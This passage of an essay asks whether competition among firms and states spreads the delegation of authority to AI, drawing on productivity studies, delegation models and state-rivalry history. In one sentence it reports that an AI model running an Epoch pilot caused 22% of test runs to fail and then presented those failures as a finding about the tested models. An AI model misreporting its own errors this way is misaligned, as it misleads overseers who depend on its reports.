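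Yet delegation may also last better than most company habits. A company loses a purchasing manager's way of negotiating when she leaves if it was never written down, whereas a pricing policy written into software stays the same until someone changes it, and the company can copy it to a new branch without error. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point about companies in general, which already pass each other large amounts of digital material, including programs. Yudkowsky's objection to inheritance therefore weakens as companies move more of their work into software, including by delegating it to AI.

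### How much selection economists have measured

Economists estimate the strength of selection by splitting an industry's productivity growth into the parts that come from businesses improving, from customers moving to businesses that were already more productive, and from businesses opening and closing. This resembles the Price equation's division of change into selection and transmission, with openings and closures added.

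Selection looks very strong in American retail. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used data on individual stores and other places of business. They found that virtually all of the growth in labour productivity came from new establishments displacing much less productive ones that closed. Much of the productivity gap was between new branches of large national chains and the independent stores that closed.

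These results are about stores, so they don't directly test Branwen's claim that firms can't replicate. A chain can't copy its head office, but it can open hundreds of branches with the same layout, suppliers and software. Inheritance among stores can therefore be good even where inheritance among companies is poor. Executives also decide where a chain opens and closes branches, so part of what this method counts as selection is planning.

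In manufacturing, by contrast, most productivity growth came from changes inside existing firms, and the movement of market share towards more productive firms added little. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found this in *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, which compared firms in the United States and Europe.

Badly run manufacturers can also stay in business for a long time. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, 2007) used interviews with managers to score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and dealt with poor performance. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But the sample had a long tail of badly managed firms, which were more common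 where competition was weak and where families had handed control to the eldest son.

Selection among these manufacturers works in the expected direction, but it is too weak to remove the worst performers quickly. None of the three studies measures delegation to AI, so they can show only how strongly markets select on other advantages. Delegation would have to give firms a very large advantage to spread through manufacturing by selection alone.

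Their implications for freight are less clear. A broker that owns no trucks can expand cheaply, which makes it more like a retail chain than a factory. Single-store retailers lost customers to national chains because they could not easily acquire the chains' buying power and distribution networks. A small freight company, however, can rent much the same AI as a large one, so it is more likely to adopt the practice than to close, unless the advantage depends on private data or size.

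### Firms that owners could copy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the inheritance objection will no longer apply once AI systems replace human workers. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he quotes Branwen's question about why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves, and accepts the answer that they are made of people, who can't be copied. If a company's workers and managers were all AI systems, its owner could copy the best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, along with all their skills and unwritten knowledge. In Patel's example, Google replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

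Patel also expects the copies to send what they learn back to a central model, which would learn from it and produce improved copies. This is a form of learning on the job, but copying a model is not. An owner could copy a frozen model as easily as one that learns, so AI can help traits pass more reliably between firms, or between branches of one firm, even if no deployed model ever improves.

The essay is about AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right. A weaker version of it does not require such systems. If a freight company has moved pricing and purchasing into software but still employs people to handle disputes, it can copy its pricing and purchasing exactly in every new branch, but must rebuild its dispute handling each time. Each job that moves to AI lets an owner copy more of the company. Delegating work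 to AI would then make firms better at passing on their traits, which is a condition for delegation itself to spread through competition.

But better copying does not guarantee stronger selection, because selection needs differences to work on. Yudkowsky's essay also describes a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of tiny self-replicating machines so that any error would scramble the whole text. Every working machine would then be an exact copy, and the population would hardly evolve. Similarly, freight companies that all rented the same model and gave it the same authority would pass on their habits perfectly, but only price and luck would determine which one customers chose.

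Whether this happens depends on who can copy a firm's methods. Patel expects intellectual property to become the core of a firm, since rivals could hire or copy equivalent talent but could not lawfully take a company's private model or the data behind it. A successful company could then copy its methods to all its branches without rivals being able to copy them. Differences between firms would last, and selection among them could become much faster than in the manufacturing studies. If software vendors instead sold the same methods to everyone, delegation would spread through purchases, without many companies having to fail.

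Patel also considers whether the first fully automated firm might take over the whole economy, since it could copy whatever it needed instead of buying it from other firms. He doubts that this is inevitable, because a company that grows too large risks losing market feedback on its plans. If one firm did take over an industry, selection among firms there would end. The owner might then make departments compete by giving more money and computing power to those that performed best, but somebody inside the company would decide what counted as good performance.

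## Whether delegating more to AI makes a firm grow

Competition spreads delegation only if companies that delegate more do better than those that delegate less. That premise can mean three different things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The claim that delegating more to AI makes a firm grow may mean only that firms grow faster if they use AI, so that a freight company with AI software does better than one that still works by telephone. It may mean that firms grow faster if they delegate more tasks, so that a company whose AI drafts every quote does better than one whose AI drafts half of them. Or it may mean that firms grow faster if they remove human authority, so that a company whose AI sets prices on its own does better than a rival that has the same AI and a pricing manager who can overrule it.

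Only the claim about authority fully supports the argument for gradual disempowerment. If AI is useful but companies do best when people keep the final say, competition will push firms to adopt the software and keep the pricing manager in her job. Delegating tasks would still matter, because people who lose their wages also lose influence as customers, but owners and managers would remain in charge.

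### Why the best amount of delegation may be less than the maximum

Suppose the freight company's AI has set a price, and someone could check it before it goes out. Let e be the chance that the price is badly wrong, L the loss if a wrong price goes out, r the chance that the checker notices, and k the cost of checking. The check is worth keeping if

r × e × L > k

A wrong price on a routine load might cost $200. If 1% of prices are wrong and the checker notices 80% of those, the check saves an average of $1.60. If it takes $3 of staff time, the company should drop it. On a year-long contract, where a wrong price might cost $50,000, the same check saves an average of $400, so it is worth two hours of a manager's time. A company that delegated both kinds of decision would make less money than one that delegated only the routine loads.

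The loss L includes more than the bad trade. Companies can be liable for what their software tells customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. A customer who learns that nobody reviewed an important contract may also take the next one elsewhere. But a quote that waits for approval may lose the load, which adds to k.

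But the best amount of delegation can change quickly. If a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, checking the contract saves $40, which is less than two hours of a manager's time costs. Checks also lose value when the checker is overworked. If she has to approve five times as many prices, she will probably miss more of the bad ones, and the company then has less reason to pay her to check. Errors, liability and trust can therefore make full delegation unprofitable today, but they don't guarantee that people will still be involved in the decision later.

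### What executives say about using AI

The broadest evidence is about whether firms benefit from using AI at all. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, mainly around the end of 2025. About 69% of their firms used AI, yet 89% of the executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%, or 2.25% in the United States.

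With effects this small, selection would spread the practice slowly. Even if the whole 1.4% became a lasting growth advantage over rivals, it would be less than half a percentage point a year. At that rate, selection alone would take more than nine centuries to bring the practice from 10% of an industry to 90%.

But most of these firms were probably not delegating much. Their most common use of AI was generating text, and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so their answers are weak evidence about a company that lets AI run its pricing. More productive firms were also more likely to use AI. This is more likely because well-run firms try new tools first than because AI helps, since nine in ten executives had noticed no effect.

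Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found gains in labour productivity that varied by sector. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because the average gain can be positive even if most firms gain nothing. Uneven gains would help the argument about competition, since selection depends on differences between firms. But a firm can become more productive without taking business from its rivals, so neither survey shows that firms using AI are displacing those that don't.

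### Whether delegating more tasks pays

Software companies provide better evidence about delegating more tasks, because they have delegated more than most firms and record every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year by adopting AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to the product.

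Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because it grows with use.

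The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in size. However, spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company gave developers AI tools without spending limits, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The study shows that people who delegate more produce more code, but not that their company sold more or grew faster than its competitors.

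Much of the extra code that AI produces may never reach a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They estimated that together these tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and finished releases by 30%.

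Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. A company whose developers wrote nearly three times as many commits would therefore have little reason to expect its customer numbers to triple.

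The researchers' explanation is that people are a bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is close to zero when each is nearly useless without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI output and human effort. If the two count equally, this gives

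output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting with one unit each of code and human work, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the amount of human work stays the same.

This result weakens the claim that delegating more tasks makes a company grow, but it also gives companies a reason to delegate authority. If reviewers and release managers are holding output down, a company that has already automated its coding has the most to gain from automating their work too. In an article from MIT Sloan, Demirer advises companies to look for places where people spend too much time and see how AI can help. At the freight company, one such place might be the manager's approval of quotes.

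### Whether the work is good enough without people

A company can remove the bottleneck profitably only if the work is good enough without human correction. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models met 65% of those standards on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

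The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Work that meets 65% of the standards may save a company less time than one might expect, because someone has to read all of it to find the parts that are wrong.

Hong and colleagues expect people to hand a task over to AI once it reaches 100% on that task. This has already happened with a basic chart-making task, which they dropped from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The economic benefits of AI could therefore stay small while models improve, then arrive suddenly, one task at a time. A survey that found no effect last year would be a poor guide to tasks that have crossed the threshold since.

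The Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, uses a similar all-or-nothing standard. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic has since improved on. That is a rapid rise, but the agent's work still fell short on about five projects in six.

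Both tests suggest that firms would usually have lost money if they had let the tested models run whole projects with no human in charge. They are weaker evidence about narrow, repetitive decisions, such as pricing a routine load, where AI may already be reliable enough.

### Whether removing human authority pays

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the company that doubled its output. As its developers produced more code, each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

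If human review had been preventing many serious mistakes, developers should have had to undo a larger share of changes after the company reduced it. He and colleagues found that this share did not rise, because each developer's reversals went up by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests went up by a factor of 1.8. This is some evidence that the company could reduce human authority without causing many more serious mistakes, but they warn that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and problems that make code harder to maintain. They also had no comparison company that adopted the same tools but kept its old level of review, and such a company might have done better still.

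Other organizations are reducing review too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30% of those from contributors who run fleets of agents. Part of this gap existed before the agents, since people reviewed only about 50% of this group's pull requests in early 2024. The figures are some evidence that authority is shifting to AI in practice, but not that the shift is profitable. An organization may stop reviewing code because review isn't worth the time, or because its reviewers can't keep up.

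Economic theory gives a reason to expect delegating to AI to be profitable eventually. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a model by Enrique Ide and Talamàs in which people have limited time and pass problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. In that model, AI that can complete projects alone raises total output more than AI that can only assist. But higher total output doesn't necessarily give any one firm an advantage, and the paper points out that firms may struggle to profit from intelligence that everyone can buy. If every freight company rents the same autonomous model, their customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. A company that refuses to use it would still suffer, because it would have to match those prices despite its higher costs.

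*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses self-driving cars as an example of markets punishing unsafe autonomy. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its cars was in a fatal crash. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. By then Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, was selling driverless rides in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

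The example supports their point about safety better than it supports human control. Regulators took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads before customers had much chance to decide the outcome, so the market did not act alone. Both Cruise and Waymo had removed the driver. Waymo's staff can advise a car that gets stuck, but the car does the driving. Waymo, which expanded more cautiously, stayed in business.

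Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its delegation of customer service to AI. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. This is consistent with the best amount of delegation being high but below the maximum, and with a company being able to exceed it by mistake.

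### Gains that arrive before losses

Klarna noticed its mistake within about a year, but a company may take much longer to notice that its staff are losing skills. Code review, for example, also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, and a count of reversed changes would not measure a drop in that knowledge.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how this can happen to one person who does many similar tasks. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and she delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI with skill a. The expected loss on a task is (1 − θ)² if she does it and (1 − a)² if the AI does. Her skill and her delegation then change at these rates:

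change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, her skill improves through the tasks she does herself and declines through those she delegates, and Δ sets how fast unused skill decays. In the second, she delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her, and κ sets how quickly she responds. The factor p(1 − p) also produces the S-shaped curves that appear when a practice spreads by selection or copying.

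If p never changed, her skill would settle at a single level that depended on p. If she adjusts p in response to results, there are two stable outcomes. She either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses her skill. A small difference in where she starts can decide which happens.

In Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. A person who starts with a skill of 0.4 would have an expected loss of 0.36 without AI. Delegating 30% of her tasks immediately lowers her average loss to about 0.33, but it also gives her less practice. Her skill rises a little, peaks below the AI's and then declines, while she delegates more and more. Eventually the AI does everything, with a loss of 0.25. If she had worked alone, she would have overtaken the AI and her loss would have approached zero.

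A better AI makes full delegation more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.5, someone whose skill is also 0.5 ends up delegating everything when her initial level of delegation is above one third. If the AI's skill is 0.8, an initial level of one ninth or even less is enough. But a better AI also reduces the final loss, which is (1 − a)², where a is the AI's skill, so the loss is only 0.01 when a is 0.9. The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, which makes delegation look worse than it would in a job where people stop improving early.

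The model contains no competing firms, so it can't show directly whether competition would reward the early gain, but simple arithmetic suggests that it could. Suppose a freight company hands its purchasing to AI and, for five years, grows 5 percentage points a year faster than a more careful rival. By then its staff no longer know the carriers well enough to catch the AI's mistakes, and the company starts growing 3 points a year slower than the rival. The rival then needs more than eight years to catch up, so the company that made the worse long-term choice is ahead for over 13 years.

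Selection would eventually correct the mistake if the careful rival stayed in business and stayed careful. But after two years of losing customers, it may have closed, or its managers could easily have decided to copy the other company. Once every company has done so, their staff lose the same skills at about the same time, and no company is left whose success would show the others what they had lost.

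Customers may not object early enough either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each type made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had drafted. These were private users, not companies buying freight, but they show how a service can earn good ratings before its customers find out how it has harmed them.

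A company can preserve its staff's pricing skills by having them price some loads by hand, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This costs money now and pays off only if the skills are needed later, so it is easiest for companies with patient owners and healthy profits. A company already losing loads to faster rivals will find it hard to justify. If the AI becomes so reliable that the skills are never needed, losing them will not put the company at a competitive disadvantage, even though nobody there could take pricing back from the AI.

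## How rivalry between states selects, and how weakly

Suppose three neighbouring countries move military freight differently. In the first, AI chooses routes and carriers; in the second, an officer approves each of the AI's choices; and in the third, officers arrange everything by telephone. States can differ in how much they delegate, as the first premise requires, but there are only about 200 of them, while a single large country can have thousands of freight companies.

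States have more trouble than firms telling whether delegating more to AI helps them. A freight company finds out within days whether its quotes win loads. A country at peace may go decades without learning whether its supply system would hold up in a war, so its generals have to judge from exercises, other countries' wars and what suppliers tell them. As for transmission, political scientists had theories about how successful methods spread between states long before anyone applied those theories to AI.

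### Elimination and imitation

Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known theory of how rivalry selects among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself, much as firms do in a market. Waltz thought this made states alike, because those that ignore successful practices lose power, and sometimes their independence, and because states imitate their most successful rivals, particularly in military matters.

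Rivalry can eliminate states even when governments don't act wisely. The political scientist John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz disliked the word "rationality" and relied on selection instead. In Mearsheimer's reading, Waltz assumed that states often act without any strategy and suffer for it. This is close to Alchian's argument that unprofitable firms disappear whatever their managers intend.

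Imitation makes states more alike in conduct than in culture, regime or history, according to lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare. All three armies might therefore end up with the same supply software, while the power to overrule it belongs to an elected minister in one country and an unaccountable general in another.

Waltz himself wrote in the same book that few states die while many firms do. He said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM over the next hundred years.

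### How war made rulers depend on their people

The sociologist Charles Tilly studied a period when states were eliminated much more often. By his count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Rulers who wanted to win wars needed money, soldiers and supplies, so they built tax offices and bureaucracies to get them. Rulers who failed to raise these resources often lost their territory to those who succeeded.

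Even this was slow, with about 0.75% of the units disappearing each year. Suppose 50 of the original 500 had shared some useful practice, and only units without it had disappeared. At that rate, it would have taken almost 300 years for those 50 to make up nine tenths of the total, with about 56 units left.

Wars also changed the states that survived them. Rulers had to bargain with people who could pay taxes or fight, and often made concessions to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly for the claim that rulers' dependence on these people helped make institutions more inclusive. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

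Rivalry between states increased many people's influence because people were the best means states had of winning. If AI becomes better than people at collecting taxes and supplying armies, the same rivalry could reward states that rely less on their people. Tilly's history shows that competition can transform institutions, but it gives no reason to expect that the changes will keep favouring citizens.

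### Dafoe's conditions

Allan Dafoe made a more general version of the argument in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, which proposed that military and economic competition limit which technologies and institutions can last. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he responded to a saying among historians that technology merely opens a door by arguing that competition forces people through it. A society can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it, and must then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

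He does not think this holds everywhere. A few people deciding what to build can largely follow their own ideas. The constraint appears at a larger scale and over longer periods, when a way of living needs resources to sustain itself and faces rivals. Its strength also depends on how much competition there is, which varies by time and place.

His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, Japan wanted little to do with the outside world. In Dafoe's account it gave up firearms so thoroughly that it forgot how to make them, although historians dispute how far this went. The sea made the country hard to invade. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

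Japan's leaders saw what might happen and changed course, so this is a case of adaptation, even though military power forced it. Nobody conquered the country or replaced its population. Dafoe accepts that wars are rare and that competition works largely through people who take the threat seriously. He compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers reject a bad wing without crashing an aircraft.

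Predictions about what a rival's AI will do could go wrong because generals may have nothing to check them against, whereas engineers can check a wind tunnel against real flights. Dafoe concedes that if military threat works through people's minds, a critic can equally attribute their behaviour to an ideology of military greatness. He also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

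*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, gives another reason for caution. It collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths are viable than people tend to assume. It is less clear that this is still true, because modern societies are in much closer contact.

### How rarely states die

Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death*. She counted 50 deaths among the 202 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2003, or about one every four years, according to *State Death in the International System*, Knowt's study notes on a 2004 article by Fazal. Most of these deaths were violent, but few states have died recently, and violent deaths virtually stopped after 1945.

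Fazal attributes the current low rate of conquest to a norm against it, which the United States has upheld. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within months. Fazal warns that conquest may become common again if American power or preferences change.

Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the greatest danger, and that power was only weakly linked to survival. Each rival may seize the buffer because it fears that the other will. The states that died were therefore not necessarily badly run. When a country disappears because of its location, its way of running an army disappears too, whether good or bad. In the Price equation, such deaths add nothing to the covariance between growth and delegation, except by chance.

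These figures may miss some losers, because a group that fails to win recognition never appears on a list of states. A 2025 book by Douglas Lemke also counts contenders that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. According to a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Lemke finds that conflict often strengthens states and that defeat raises their risk of death. But the norm since 1945 appears to have protected unrecognized contenders even more than sovereign states, so selection today still looks weak when they are included.

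States don't reproduce in a way that spreads successful traits. Most new states since 1945 came from the break-up of empires and federations. Some kept the laws of their former rulers, but a country with an unusually good supply corps doesn't found new countries with equally good ones. Because states also rarely die, almost any spread of delegation among them must come from imitation and fear.

States can also find it difficult to imitate their rivals. *Engines of Power*, a paper that uses the history of electricity to think about AI, argues that armies need talent, industry and infrastructure from the civilian economy to exploit a technology with so many uses. Within a year, a defence ministry can copy a rival's decision to let AI run its supplies, but building a software industry like the rival's takes longer. The ministry can buy software from abroad, but then it depends on a foreign supplier.

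### Whether growth could replace conquest

A country can lose influence without losing a war if its rivals' economies grow much faster. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly everything.

If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. Davidson considers what might happen if AI and robots let countries turn output into more labour, which then produces more output. Growth would keep accelerating. He illustrates this with the equation

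Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the first has doubled its output, the second has grown by only half, and the first has two thirds of the total. When the first has grown tenfold, its share is about 86%.

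In this example, the bigger country wins whatever its policy on delegation. Growth would select for delegation only if delegating more made a country grow faster. A model from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving comes closer to that case, because its countries start using AI productively at different times. The same delay leaves a country further behind when the leader is growing quickly. A country five years behind has about 91% of the leader's income if the leader grows by 2% a year, and about 40% if the leader grows by 20%. In the model's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

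Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth so much. He also thinks a country would need to start with more than half of world output to pull ahead alone, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half through its lead in AI, and that it already has more than half if its allies are included.

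Davidson takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads. Copying an invention is easier than making it, and competing American AI companies would want to sell their services to foreign factories. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many of those sales, which would hurt its own economy. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, coordinated effort. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, replied that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if AI progressed much faster, a head start of years, or perhaps months, might be enough even for a small country.

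The spread of technology has mixed effects on gradual disempowerment. If AI spreads quickly, countries' shares of output stay closer together and selection among countries stays weak, but every country gains the means to delegate to AI. If the leader keeps its best AI to itself, selection could become much stronger, but the countries falling behind would have less capable AI to delegate to.

Governments may also act on the prospect of such a gap long before it exists. In January 2026, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asked whether AI would separate leading economies from the rest, as the Industrial Revolution had. It called the future impact uncertain, but described the administration's work towards American dominance in AI and quoted President Trump's declaration that America would win the race.

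### Reasons to delegate that need no rival

Geopolitical competition is only one of three incentives that Kulveit and colleagues give for states to adopt AI. They think this incentive is particularly strong where moving first brings an advantage, as it may in military matters, economic planning and diplomacy. The other two would exist even if there were only one state.

States also have reasons other than rivalry to adopt AI, and one is administrative efficiency. AI can process large amounts of data at any hour, apply a policy more consistently than thousands of officials, and may cost less in the long run. A tax office, for example, may let AI choose which returns to audit simply to save money.

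AI also offers governments tighter control. Human officials can take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse an order they think is wrong. AI systems would do none of these things, provided the government can control them. This appeals most to rulers who value stability most, and it gives them a reason to replace their subordinates while keeping the final decision for themselves.

A government would want cheap administration and obedient officials with or without foreign rivals, so automation in government is weak evidence that rivalry between states is driving delegation. Fear of a foreign enemy could even slow delegation if the ruler still needs willing soldiers. An agreement between states to keep people in control could reduce the pressure from rivals, but it would not remove the domestic reasons to automate.

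### Armed forces and their suppliers

Armed forces should provide the clearest evidence of rivalry, because their main job is preparing for enemies. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy in which he ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In it he also told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. The strategy shows that senior officials feel pressure to adopt AI quickly, but not that the countries adopting it fastest gain an advantage.

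Armies can adopt a technology for reasons other than rivalry between states. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* identifies several in the United States, including confirmation bias, a "can-do" military culture and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. Competition between the army, navy and other services also contributes. Even when states do compete, removing restrictions may not be the best way to win. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* compares three models of military AI adoption and argues that constraints can speed up innovation, while abundance can slow it down.

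A dispute between the defence department and the AI company Anthropic shows how a state can penalize a supplier for limiting what its AI may do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

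The department relied on two separate legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one of them unlawful and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority in the 2–1 decision held that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

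This is selection among firms, with the state as the customer. A supplier that attaches conditions can lose business to one that does not, and because the restrictions also apply to contractors, the loss can be larger than the original contract. Other AI companies can see this and may decide not to ask for similar conditions. But the August ruling shows that a government's power to punish a supplier has limits, at least where courts are independent.

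The dispute is less clear as evidence of rivalry between states. A department worried about foreign armies might refuse limits on autonomous weapons, but domestic surveillance has more to do with the incentive to tighten control, which exists even without a foreign rival. The department's demand to use Claude for all lawful purposes doesn't show that it planned to do either. Winning the argument also wouldn't have given Claude authority, since the immediate question was whether a company's managers or government officials should decide how the military uses it.

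## Who sets the conditions that competition selects under

Competition favours whatever laws, customers and lenders reward. The Pentagon, for example, penalized a supplier for wanting limits on the use of its AI. A customer that large could instead have made such limits profitable by buying only from suppliers that set them. The fourth premise, that nothing reverses the rise in delegation, therefore depends partly on what lawmakers, customers and lenders choose.

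Law can even make the better performer lose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual AI scenarios, Jedlička (2026) mentions Britain's railway "gauge war". In the 1840s the Great Western Railway used broader track than its rivals, and its trains were faster in official trials. Parliament still made the narrower gauge the standard for new lines in 1846, and the last broad-gauge trains ran in 1892. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues more generally that the way people set up a society partly defines which types are fit.

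### How a law can reverse a growth advantage

Suppose two freight brokers each have revenue of $100 million a year. One lets AI choose carriers without asking anyone, while a manager at the other approves every choice. The first company saves $5 million a year, or 5% of its revenue. If each 1% of revenue saved adds 1 percentage point of growth, the first company grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the second.

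The legislature then makes brokers pay for crashes caused by any carrier that they booked without a person's approval. If the first company can expect one such crash every two years, at $16 million each, the law costs it an average of $8 million a year:

growth advantage = 5 − (0.5 × 16) = −3 points

If each kind of company starts with half the industry's business, the delegating kind has about 62% after ten years without the law and about 43% with it. The change would probably come much sooner, because insurers would charge for the risk in the first year and managers would bring back approvals.

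The result depends on enforcement. If victims can prove that nobody approved the booking in only a third of cases, the expected cost falls to about $2.7 million, and delegating still gives a 2.3-point advantage. A safer model could also restore the advantage. With a quarter as many crashes, the cost is $2 million and the advantage is 3 points. Liability should reward safer models if the aim is fewer crashes, but this does little to protect human control. A company whose AI never books an unsafe carrier would owe nothing, even if nobody there could change how the AI chooses.

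A law requiring a person to approve every carrier would address authority directly. Both companies would have to pay a manager to do this, and if she did the job properly, the first company would lose its whole advantage. But that company could also comply by giving her three seconds per booking, which would preserve most of its 5-point advantage and leave most of the real authority with the AI.

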